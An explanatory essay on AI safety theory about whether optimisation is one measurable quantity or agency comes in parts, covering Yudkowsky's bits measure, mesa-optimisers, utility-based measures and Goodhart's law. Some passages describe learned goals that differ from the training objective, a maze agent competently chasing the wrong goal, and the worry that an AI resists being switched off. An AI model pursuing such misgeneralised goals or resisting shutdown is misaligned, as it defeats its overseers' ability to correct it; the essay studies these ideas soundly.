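# Optimisation as a single quantity, or agency in parts: two approaches in AI safety theory

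## What optimisation and agency mean, and the three claims in dispute

Optimisation, as AI safety theorists use the word, is any process that makes outcomes ranked high by some ordering come about more than they otherwise would. An engineer who designs a working car is optimising, and on most accounts so is natural selection when it produces an eye. In *Optimization* (2008), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. It consists of very roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would give anything a person could drive, so its designers had to find one of the rare arrangements that would. The Corolla is optimised even though it is not the best possible car, since faster and safer ones could exist.

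Theorists of AI safety care about optimisation because they worry about systems that could push the world a long way towards outcomes nobody wants. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that discussing such systems required only the notion of a "powerful optimization process". A machine could wipe out humanity whether or not it was "really" intelligent. Other theorists have since argued that the notion combines several distinct things. The single-quantity view treats optimisation as one thing, with one scale, one definition or one underlying capacity. The component view splits optimisation, or the broader idea of agency, into parts that can vary separately.

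### The basic terms

An objective is the criterion by which a process scores options or outcomes, such as the number of games won, photographs labelled correctly or offspring left. A policy is the rule by which a system maps what it observes to what it does, and it can be as short as "below 19 degrees, switch the heating on". A world-model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work. The system can use it to estimate the results of an action before taking it. A system can have a policy or a world-model without the other. A thermostat that follows the heating rule has no world-model, and a weather simulation models the atmosphere in detail but takes no actions.

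The word "agent" is harder to define. People apply it to systems that have enough of a cluster of properties, including planning, autonomy and goal-directedness, but they disagree about which of these matter. A system is goal-directed to the degree that pursuit of some goal explains what it does. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, offered a usable version, in which a system is goal-directed if there is some goal such that an observer can predict what the system will do in new circumstances by working out which behaviour best achieves that goal. He had to restrict what counts as a goal, because otherwise every object has at least the goal of doing exactly what it does. The restriction should allow "human well-being" but exclude "pick actions that start with the letter A". Some philosophers doubt that any restriction will make goal-directedness measurable. Rajcic and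 Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure it objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states.

### Training a model and running it

Engineers create a modern AI model by choosing an objective and a learning algorithm, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the model scores better on the objective. This process is clearly optimisation, but whether the finished model itself optimises when it runs is a separate question.

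*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for. Every trained system has a purpose, but it may not have a goal. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because a person searched through possible designs for one that would. The cap itself does no searching, and an ordinary image classifier is in much the same position. But training could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the plan with the best result. Such a network, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, would be doing its own optimisation in addition to the optimisation that produced it.

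They illustrate the gap with evolution, but warn against relying heavily on the analogy. Evolution favours organisms that pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out routines that evolution has already selected. Humans also work out ways to get what they want, which is not the same as evolution's objective. Some, for example, decide to have no children. A trained model can likewise have an objective that differs from the one used to train it. Once training stops, its outputs depend on what training left inside it and no longer on the objective the engineers wrote down.

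### Four systems

Later sections return to the same four cases, because theorists disagree about how to classify them.

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It has no world-model and does not compare options, but it keeps the room at a temperature the room would not otherwise stay at, and it keeps correcting when somebody opens a window.

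A chess program such as Deep Blue or Stockfish examines a great many possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. It has a kind of world-model, which covers only the board. For someone playing against a strong program, it is far easier to predict that the program will win than to predict its next move, and Yudkowsky considers this the characteristic sign of an optimiser.

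In natural selection, variants arise and some leave more copies than others, which over a long time produces organisms such as rabbits. The process has no body, foresight or representation of anything. Yudkowsky counts it as an optimisation process, though he calls it stupid by human standards because human engineers get results with far less time and material. Of the four cases, it most resembles training, since it produces organisms in roughly the way that a learning algorithm produces models.

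A language-model agent is the newest and least settled case. It is built around a neural network that engineers first train to continue text and then train further to carry out tasks. Surrounding software executes what the network writes, such as a web search or a piece of code, and feeds the result back in, after which the network writes its next step. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether such a system has a world-model, makes plans or pursues a goal, and each may be only partly true. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the model GPT-OSS-20B on navigating a grid. The agent mostly behaved as though it were pursuing its goal, and probes of its internal states found a coarse map and short-term plans. Yet objects that looked like goals but did nothing could divert it. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, so the result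 does not show how far the strongest systems would be fooled.

### How the dispute arose

Yudkowsky set out the single-quantity view in September 2008, in the post with the Corolla example, where he proposed measuring optimisation in bits. He developed the measure that October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The dispute took its present form in mid-2019. On 31 May, the first part of the learned-optimisation paper appeared on LessWrong, the forum where much of this theory has been developed. It reserved the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally. Two days later, the researcher Abram Demski replied with *Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019), which argued that the usual notion of an optimiser covers two clusters: selection, which tries many options and keeps the best, and control, which steers along a single path using feedback. A year later, *AGI safety from first principles*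 (Ngo 2020) divided agency, rather than optimisation, into self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

The question remains open. Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) still draws on Demski's distinction. In May 2026, Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* proposed another division, between behaviour guided by predictions and behaviour shaped by a selection process. That same month, Yudkowsky edited the LessWrong wiki's entry on optimisation, which still presents a single notion.

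### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that optimisation is one thing may be making any of the three claims below, and much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from not saying which.

The one-scale claim is that a single unit can measure how much optimisation any process does, from a thermostat to a civilisation. Yudkowsky's candidate is, roughly, how improbable such a good result would be without optimisation, measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) gives a precedent. "Information" was a vague word until Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication showed that bits could measure it consistently in very different settings. mattmacdermott asks whether the same could be done for optimisation, and seems right to leave the question open, because the precedent shows only that a vague concept can be made measurable.

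The one-definition claim is that a single criterion picks out all optimisers and nothing else. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define" and noted how many people had tried. By his own paper's criterion, a system is an optimiser if it runs a search internally. By Yudkowsky's, it is one if an observer can predict the outcome better by supposing a target than by following the mechanism. A ball rolling down a complicated mountain fails Yudkowsky's test, since it gets stuck in the first deep pit, and an observer can predict which pit only from the local slope. Stockfish passes both tests. A plant fails Hubinger's test, which Demski thought was a pity, because plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings and seem to him relatively agent-like.

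Even a single author can find it hard to use one definition consistently. The wiki entry describes an optimisation process as searching for actions and plans that it predicts will hit an improbable target, but the entry also includes natural selection, which doesn't make predictions.

The one-capacity claim is the boldest, and it concerns how minds work. On this view, capability, planning and the pursuit of goals all come from one underlying ability, so a developer who builds enough of the first will get the others too. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a related idea, that intelligence involves two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reports the book's argument that the two blend together, because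 a system may have to run experiments to predict the physical world accurately, and running experiments is steering. The reviewer answers that a weather model able to run experiments would forecast better but would still have no control over the weather. This is a fair objection to the idea that a good predictor already steers whatever it predicts, but it doesn't rule out the weaker possibility that training for very hard predictions tends to build planning machinery.

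### Holding one claim without the others

Yudkowsky's own writing shows that the one-scale claim does not imply the one-capacity claim. Natural selection can score very high in bits without doing any planning. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, he also declined to equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires efficiency and breadth. Other writers drew the terms closer together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, used "optimization power" for a concept of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes breadth part of the term's meaning.

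Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by whether it contains a search of the right kind, so their definition needs no scale. They assume that internal search gives a system coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A person could also accept the one-capacity claim and reject the scale, just as a doctor can attribute a fever and a rash to one infection without thinking that all illness can be measured in a single unit.

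The component view can also be split into separate claims. Demski rejects the one-definition claim outright. He accepts that one can ask how small a target a missile hits, just as one can for a search algorithm, but he objects that the answer for the missile depends on which unrealised alternatives the analyst chooses to count. He partly concedes the one-capacity claim, observing that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Ngo uses a list of six items to challenge a different idea, that agency is a single property, so someone could accept all six and still measure the optimisation of chess programs in bits.

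### Why the difference matters for safety

Whether an AI system is a strong optimiser is a different question from whether it will pursue a goal in situations it has never met, though the two sound alike. A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the difference. Engineers train an agent to get through mazes and reward it whenever it reaches a door. In every training maze the doors happen to be red. After training, the agent reaches the door each time, which a random walker would seldom do, so within those mazes it counts as a strong optimiser on any measure based on results.

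The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and some red objects. It may go to the blue door or, just as reliably, to the red objects, because training rewarded "reach a door" and "reach something red" identically. The paper describes these two outcomes, but the agent may also wander about uselessly, if training gave it only a bundle of reflexes that happened to suit the old mazes. Douglas's division suggests that this third outcome would be fairly common. He writes that selection produces things that generalise poorly outside the conditions that shaped them, whereas a system guided by predictions keeps achieving its goal in any situation its world-model covers. He supports this with familiar cases, such as the human appetite for ice cream, and not with experiments on AI systems.

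All three agents have the same training score, but in the new maze one pursues the intended goal, one pursues the wrong goal, and the third pursues none. The third agent wanders, which is a nuisance. Safety theorists fear the second kind, which heads for red things, because it is still competent in the new maze but no longer useful. The best-known worry in the field, that an AI will resist being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, is also a prediction about a novel circumstance, as Shah points out. It applies to systems that bring a goal into that circumstance, and a high score in familiar circumstances does not establish that a system will do so.

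People who accept the one-capacity claim will expect wandering agents to become rare as systems grow stronger, and can treat a system's measured strength as reasonable warning that it pursues goals. Those who reject the claim need a second test, using blue doors, to detect goal pursuit.

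## Measuring optimisation as a number of bits

Yudkowsky's measure makes precise the claim that optimisation can be measured on a single scale. It uses a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a baseline, the probability each outcome would have without optimisation. The score expresses how improbable it would be, under that baseline, to get an outcome at least as good as the one the process achieved.

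### The calculation

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives a recipe with four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes.
2. Give each outcome its baseline probability. In the simplest case all outcomes are equally likely.
3. See which outcome the process achieved, and add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome at least as good.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total.

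The optimisation power of an outcome x is −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x), where P is the baseline probability.

mattmacdermott (Matt MacDermott, writing with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel) gives a small example. There are eight equally likely outcomes and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the baseline probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. For a larger case, take a result so good that random trying would match it about once in a million attempts. It scores log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits.

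The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that anyone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Each extra bit halves the probability, so even very small probabilities get manageable scores. The scores for independent targets can also be added. A process that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and, independently, a one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a one-in-32 target, which is 5 bits.

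Anyone can produce a high score by choosing the preference ordering after seeing the outcome. For example, whatever sequence thirty tosses of a fair coin give, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by treating the mind's preferences as a hypothesis, which must shorten the observer's total description of events even after counting the bits needed to state what the mind wants and how powerful it is. Specifying one particular sequence takes about 30 bits, so an observer who infers the preference from the tosses saves nothing. The hypothesis shortens the total description only if it also helps to predict what happens next.

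### What chance alone scores

Scoring the simplest optimiser gives a feel for the unit. This optimiser draws n options at random from the baseline and keeps the best one. If the outcomes form a continuous range, so that ties never occur, its average score has an exact formula.

Let U be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as a single random draw. The draw lands in the top tenth one time in ten and in the top hundredth one time in a hundred, so U is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The score is −log₂ U, which equals −ln U divided by ln 2. The chance that −ln U exceeds a positive number t is the chance that U is below e^−t, which is e^−t. So −ln U has the exponential distribution with mean 1, which also describes the lifetime in years of a light bulb that lasts one year on average and is no more likely to fail when old than when new.

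The best of n draws has the largest of n such values, so its average value is the average lifetime of the longest-lasting of n bulbs. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average. The surviving bulbs are as likely to fail as new ones, so the next failure comes on average 1/(n−1) of a year later, and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for an average of one year. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the n-th harmonic number, H_n. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, so the best of n random draws scores H_n / ln 2 on average.

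| Random draws, n | H_n | Average score of the best, in bits | log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.16 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 3.01 | 2 |
| 16 | 3.38 | 4.88 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 10.80 | 9.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 20.76 | 19.93 |

For large n the formula comes to about log₂ n + 0.83, so doubling the number of draws adds roughly one bit. A process that can only guess at random would therefore need about a million times as many tries to reach 40 bits as to reach 20.

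The single random draw in the first row averages 1.44 bits, even though it involves no optimisation, because the scale gives zero to the worst possible outcome and a positive score to anything better. Subtracting 1.44 from every score would not correct this, because the average score from chance depends on how the outcomes are divided up. With eight equally likely outcomes, it is 1.09 bits. This matters little for a result of 20 bits, but a result of 2 or 3 bits is very weak evidence of optimisation, since chance alone reaches 3 bits one time in eight.

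Even a larger score is weaker evidence of an optimiser than it appears, because its strength as evidence also depends on how well optimisers usually perform. Yudkowsky wrote that the measure fits directly into Bayesian reasoning, because a highly optimised result would be very surprising if no optimiser existed. A commenter replied that if any optimiser that could be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

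### What the measure offers

The measure allows comparisons between otherwise unrelated domains. A chess move, a car design and a protein can each be ranked against alternatives, and each has some probability of arising without optimisation. The measure can also be applied without knowing how a process works inside. This makes it useful for AI systems whose internal workings nobody understands well, and allows natural selection to be compared with an engineer.

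Yudkowsky did not expect people to calculate the measure often, because for most real problems nobody can list the outcomes, let alone weigh them. He offered it as an ideal that practical methods approximate.

He also did not equate intelligence with raw bits, and his discussion of Deep Blue shows why the two differ. For the programmers, writing the program was a single piece of optimisation, but the program has to optimise anew in every game. Because independent scores add, a program that wins a thousand games scores about a thousand times as many bits as it would for winning one, without becoming any more intelligent. Comparisons between chess programs therefore have to fix the number of games.

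### Choosing the baseline

The same result can score high or low depending on the baseline. Yudkowsky noted that people tend to judge a solution against what an ordinary person would find obvious, so a solution that no chimpanzee could find may score almost nothing. He thought people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress because they compared machines with a competent human rather than with random noise.

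A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's second post on the subject, quotes an essay, *Meaning & Agency* (2023), that raises a deeper difficulty. The essay uses an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one of the 59,049 possible routes gets there in time, the friend scores 15.8 bits against a baseline of random turns. But Yudkowsky actually expects to arrive whichever way his friend turns, and against that baseline the score is close to zero. To get the higher figure, he has to forget that his friend is a competent driver while remembering everything else about the city. The essay expresses doubt that anyone could write a general procedure for this selective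 forgetting without first having a way to detect agents, and concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

One reply is to measure the baseline by experiment. In the discussion under mattmacdermott's post, a commenter describes a robot that tidies a room. The room would have a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. The robot makes it tidy and so scores 11 bits. An analyst who distrusts imaginary alternatives can set up the same messy room with and without the robot and record what happens.

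This answers the objection for robots and rooms, though the analyst still has to decide whether the comparison room should contain no robot or one that moves at random. It doesn't help with natural selection or a civilisation, because nobody can run the world again without them. The measure's main attraction was that it allowed comparisons across domains, but those comparisons are only as sound as the match between baselines, since twenty bits against random noise is a different achievement from twenty bits against a competent rival.

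### Armstrong's objections

The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) whether anyone had a rigorous version of the measure. He objected, among other things, that it reflects how hard a solution is to find by chance, but not how good the solution is. He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its plan is ten thousand bits more improbable than the best human plan but only slightly better.

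Commenters replied that this is a feature of the problem, not the optimiser. If half of all solutions to some problem have a value of at least 0.99 on a scale that stops at 1, the first bit of optimisation guarantees 0.99 and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01. An AI that achieves all those bits has still done something extremely improbable, but there was little left to gain. The reply is correct, but it concedes that a number of bits does not measure the size of an AI's effects, which is what Armstrong and others worried about those effects want to know.

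Later the same year he developed another objection, which he credited to the commenter Tim Tyler, about the size of the space of outcomes. A machine that has to print a whole number, and prefers smaller numbers, prints 0. If the printer can print ten digits, there are ten billion possible numbers and the machine scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the same trivial choice scores 66 bits. The mistake is to treat every printable number as equally likely. If the baseline is what the printer would produce without the machine, a longer printout need not change the score. The objection therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and it still applies to any measure that simply counts outcomes.

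Armstrong also noticed that the measure mixes a system's abilities with its position. A foolish king gets more of what he wants than a brilliant peasant, so he scores higher. Armstrong did not consider this a defect, since people who worry about powerful systems want to know what a system can do in its actual circumstances. But the same feature can mislead, because a system with a nearly unattainable goal will score low for repeatedly failing, even though it may do great damage while trying.

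The comments under his first post include a longer argument about computing resources. Tyler complained that the measure ignores them, so a program that tries every possibility gets the maximum score. Armstrong answered that the measure accounts for them through the outcome, because a program that would need a billion years to finish achieves nothing before its time runs out. They came close to agreeing that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has, rather than to an algorithm by itself.

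### Easy acts with high scores

Another commenter there compared two tasks. The first is to find the number that makes a sum come out right, which is subtraction. The second is to find the true and false values that make a long logical formula true, and no known method is fast in every case. A designer can set up the tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either one. Both solutions then score the same number of bits, even though a pocket calculator can do the first task and a program that could do the second efficiently would be an enormous advance.

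An example from the discussion under mattmacdermott's post reverses this. A person can press one of two buttons. One brings about the best world she can imagine, and the other gives her a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more because its outcome is near the very top of her ordering.

Yudkowsky had already answered a similar complaint in 2008. He said he was only adding up probability over the outcomes, not describing how hard they are to find by any particular method. One kind of search may immediately solve a problem that another cannot solve, so effort depends on the searcher in a way that his measure does not. In his view, measuring how impressive a solution is would require a separate and more complicated quantity. A later commenter on his post drew the same distinction between power, which an observer sees from outside, and effort, which depends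 on what the search inside had to do.

The baseline also explains much of the button case. If the alternative to this person is somebody who presses a button at random, the wonderful world has a baseline probability of one half and scores one bit, while the taco scores zero. The large gap appears only when the analyst counts all possible worlds as alternatives, including those that neither button could produce. The commenter who invented the case anticipated this answer but found it unsatisfying, arguing that working out what would have happened by default is "the entire problem", because it amounts to working out which goals are hard.

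### Whether knowledge makes optimisation vanish

Garrett Baker, also commenting on mattmacdermott's post, objected to using probabilities at all. If the score depends on how surprising a result is, an engineer who understands a program completely and can predict its result should give it a score of zero. For that engineer, the program would no longer count as an optimiser.

Alex Altair, a researcher who has worked for years on a general theory of optimisation, replied that the surprise is conditional. The observer asks how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, and can ask this even while knowing that there is one. In the case of the tidying robot, learning how the robot works leaves its score at 11 bits, while becoming more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score.

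Baker was not persuaded. He compared the proposal to explaining what an atom is by describing how well the hypothesis "an atom is here" predicts the world, which seemed to him a poor foundation for atomic theory. Altair then said that Yudkowsky's number measures how much optimisation is happening but does not define optimisation. He defined optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. He compared the number to length, which can tell us how much of an object there is, even though "object" does not mean "a thing with length".

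Altair's distinction answers the worry that complete knowledge would mean there were no optimisers, because the definition doesn't mention anyone's knowledge. It also means that the bits cannot settle the one-definition claim, since they only measure something that another criterion has already identified. That criterion is very broad. Altair's definition includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a crater, because the ball moves up an ordering that ranks lower positions higher. Yudkowsky's own test for an optimiser excluded a similar ball.

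Speed is a closer comparison for optimisation than length is. Two people who measure a table will agree on its length without first agreeing on what the table might otherwise have been. Speed is also real, but it has no value until someone says what it is relative to.

### Gambles, and how much better one outcome is than another

Because the measure uses only an ordering, it gives a small improvement and a huge one the same score if they have the same rank. This causes most trouble when a process has uncertain results. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score such a process by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes, and *Optimisation Measures* contains an example where this method gives the worse of two actions more optimisation power. Three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and are worth 0, 3 and 4. One action gets the middle outcome for certain, which is worth 3 and scores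 0.58 bits. The other gives an even chance of the best and the worst, which is worth only 2 on average but scores 0.79 bits.

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) develops this point by arguing that an ordering alone does not determine whether a half chance of the best outcome and a half chance of the third best is preferable to a near-certainty of the second best. It also does not determine how to combine results over time. If a system improves its surroundings, lets them worsen and then improves them again, an analyst has to pick a moment at which to measure, because ranks are not quantities and cannot be averaged. Using bits as though they were quantities removes both difficulties, but it turns the bits into a reward, and optimisation becomes the familiar problem of maximising reward.

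Altair accepts the limitation but draws the opposite conclusion. In his view, optimisation is only movement up an ordering. An agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another when it chooses between gambles, which natural selection never does. He sees this as one difference between agency and optimisation. His position is consistent but considerably less useful in practice, since nearly every AI system of interest acts under uncertainty.

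### Repairs that use utility

The obvious fix is to replace the ordering with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. These numbers have no natural zero or unit, so multiplying them all by ten or adding a hundred to each changes none of the agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. A satisfactory measure of optimisation should therefore not depend on the choice of zero or unit, but most of the simple candidates do.

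In 2012, Altair tried a measure based on how fast expected utility is rising. In the version that *Optimisation Measures* considers, the score is the gain in expected utility divided by the size of the baseline's expected utility. An improvement from 10 to 15 scores 0.5. Adding 90 to every utility doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the same improvement then runs from 100 to 105 and scores 0.05.

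MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to avoid this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. Their score is the negative logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities no longer matters, but the score now depends on the worst outcome even if it could never happen. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, achieving the best scores 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe worth −1,000 that has no chance of occurring raises the score to 1.58 bits. They say that such a catastrophe can make the score arbitrarily low, but under their formula it raises the score towards Yudkowsky's original figure. Their objection still holds, because an impossible event should not change the score in either direction.

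John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) seemed to offer a more natural way to measure optimisation in bits. He described optimising a system as making its state describable in fewer bits under a particular code, and showed that this is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Each outcome is assigned a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, and the code gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions. Each extra unit of utility then shortens the ideal description by exactly one bit. For example, outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and ideal description lengths of 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits.

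Because the equivalence is exact, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think it gives no useful unit. The bits are utility units, so their scale is just as arbitrary. Multiplying the utilities by ten makes each step up the list save ten bits, although the agent's preferences haven't changed. A commenter suggested that real systems may have a natural scale, because they choose better options more often without always choosing the best, and how strongly they favour the better ones could fix the unit. MacDermott agreed that this might be so, and asked how anyone would find the scale. Although it doesn't supply a unit of measurement, Wentworth's equivalence may still be valuable for thinking about what optimisers do.

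Yudkowsky's post already included a fix for some of these problems. He suggested that an analyst who knows the utility function and the probable consequences of each plan can rank whole plans by expected utility and ask how improbable it would be to pick one at least as good as the chosen plan. Rescaling has no effect because the calculation uses only the ranking of plans. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the safer action now correctly scores higher. But this method needs a baseline over all possible plans, which is harder to specify than a baseline over outcomes, and the score still doesn't measure how much better one plan is than the next.

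### What the impossibility result shows

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a utility-based measure and asked whether anything could satisfy it. They assume a finite set of outcomes. The measure takes in a baseline distribution over outcomes, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function. *Optimisation Measures* sets out six formal conditions:

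- Small changes in the inputs never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- If somebody chooses between two actions by tossing a weighted coin, the score is the correspondingly weighted average of the two actions' scores.

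A seventh condition, which they admit is informal, is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. By "interesting" they mean that it should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

They prove that a measure meets the first six conditions only if it is itself the expected value of a utility function, rescaled so that the baseline scores zero. The condition about weighted coins means that every outcome has its own score, and that an action's score is the average over the outcomes it may produce. Since higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, these individual scores rank every gamble just as the utilities do. By a standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so the scores are the original utilities rescaled. One such measure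 divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two reference outcomes. If those outcomes are worth 0 and 100, an action that raises expected utility from 20 to 50 scores 0.3.

The post's six formal conditions are compatible, except in the special case of an agent indifferent between all outcomes, where the demand for smoothness conflicts with the freedom to rescale. The "impossibility" in its subtitle comes from the seventh condition and depends on the judgement that rescaled utility is not interesting, so the post doesn't prove that such measures cannot exist. The writers call the theorem moderately strong evidence, and note that a cleverer choice of unit might still give something worthwhile. A commenter on their first post proposed counting how many standard deviations an action gains over the baseline's expected utility. This satisfies the spirit of the conditions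 and has a clear meaning, but it doesn't measure optimisation in bits.

Dropping a condition allows a different result. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematics of agency, proposed dropping the one about weighted coins. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would have achieved a result at least as good, so wasted motion does not raise an action's score. He measures disturbance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The proposal meets the other five conditions, but the formula as the post gives it assigns an infinite score to a robot that is certain to tidy the room. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give the robot the familiar 11 bits.

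A commenter raised a different objection to the conditions. Suppose someone wants to maximise their income, and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so the fifth condition gives it the higher score, though getting away with robbery is surely harder. The reply was that one may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, not for difficult feats that achieve little. Both intuitions are reasonable, but they call for different measures. Yudkowsky's bits fit the commenter's intuition because they track how improbable a success is, whereas the six conditions track how much it is worth.

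MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then stopped work on the project, suggesting that a successor look for a rule about how scores should combine over a sequence of steps. They also listed reasons why the search might be misguided. Utility may already be the right measure, or Altair may be right that optimisation has nothing to do with utility. They may also have put elegance ahead of usefulness by borrowing the form of information theory, and a good unit may emerge only when people need one to solve a specific problem. Engineers who draw several answers from a language model and keep the best have such a problem, and they can use the model's ordinary output as a baseline.

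## Whether one unit predicts the harm of over-optimising

Engineers who keep the best of several answers need a score to choose by. That score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) return to the original wording of Charles Goodhart's warning about proxies. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

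*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model answers a question in one of three ways. Two of the answers occur 49% of the time each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third occurs 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4. The proxy mixes quality with something irrelevant and scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. It seems reliable on ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but it gives the highest score to the rare answer, which is the worst of the three.

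Suppose engineers draw several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The average true quality is 0.743 with one draw and rises to 0.844 with four, because a mediocre answer is seldom kept. It falls to 0.762 with 16 draws and to 0.466 with 100, because 100 draws usually include a rare answer with a high proxy score but low true quality.

Goodhart's law gives a way to test whether optimisation is a single quantity. If it is, equal amounts of optimisation applied to the same proxy should do similar damage, whatever the method.

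### KL divergence as an amount of optimisation

Researchers who train language models usually measure the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares the optimised model's outputs with the original model's. For each output, they divide its probability after optimisation by its probability before and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimised model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. An unchanged model has a KL divergence of zero.

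KL divergence is closely related to Yudkowsky's measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers a process that draws answers from the original model until one falls in a target set. For this process, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in the set. If that probability is 1 in 2,048, the KL divergence is 11 bits, the same as the tidying robot's score.

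The two measures disagree about best-of-n sampling, the method of drawing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the original model's answers that score below it. For one random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities:

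KL = average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

Across random answers, −ln u follows the same distribution as the light-bulb lifetimes in the calculation of chance scores. The best answer has the smallest of n such values, like the first of n bulbs to fail, so its −ln u averages 1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, whereas the average-rank measure gave the same procedure 4.88 bits. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the rank measure depends on how high the chosen answer ranks, while KL depends on how far the whole distribution has moved. For large n the difference approaches about 2.28 bits, so someone comparing only best-of-n runs could use either measure.

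Other conventions differ by more than a constant. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, lists bounds for several ways of measuring the distance between the two distributions. One is KL with the distributions swapped, which comes to n − 1 − ln n. For n = 16 that is 12.2 nats, and for large n it roughly doubles when n doubles.

The derivation also assumes that draws never tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the usual formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, such as "yes" and "no". However many draws the engineers take, the KL cannot exceed ln 2, or one bit, which is the KL of a model that always gives the better output, yet the formula grows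 without limit. The formula is accurate for long, varied answers, because its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest output. With 16 draws and no answer likelier than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.
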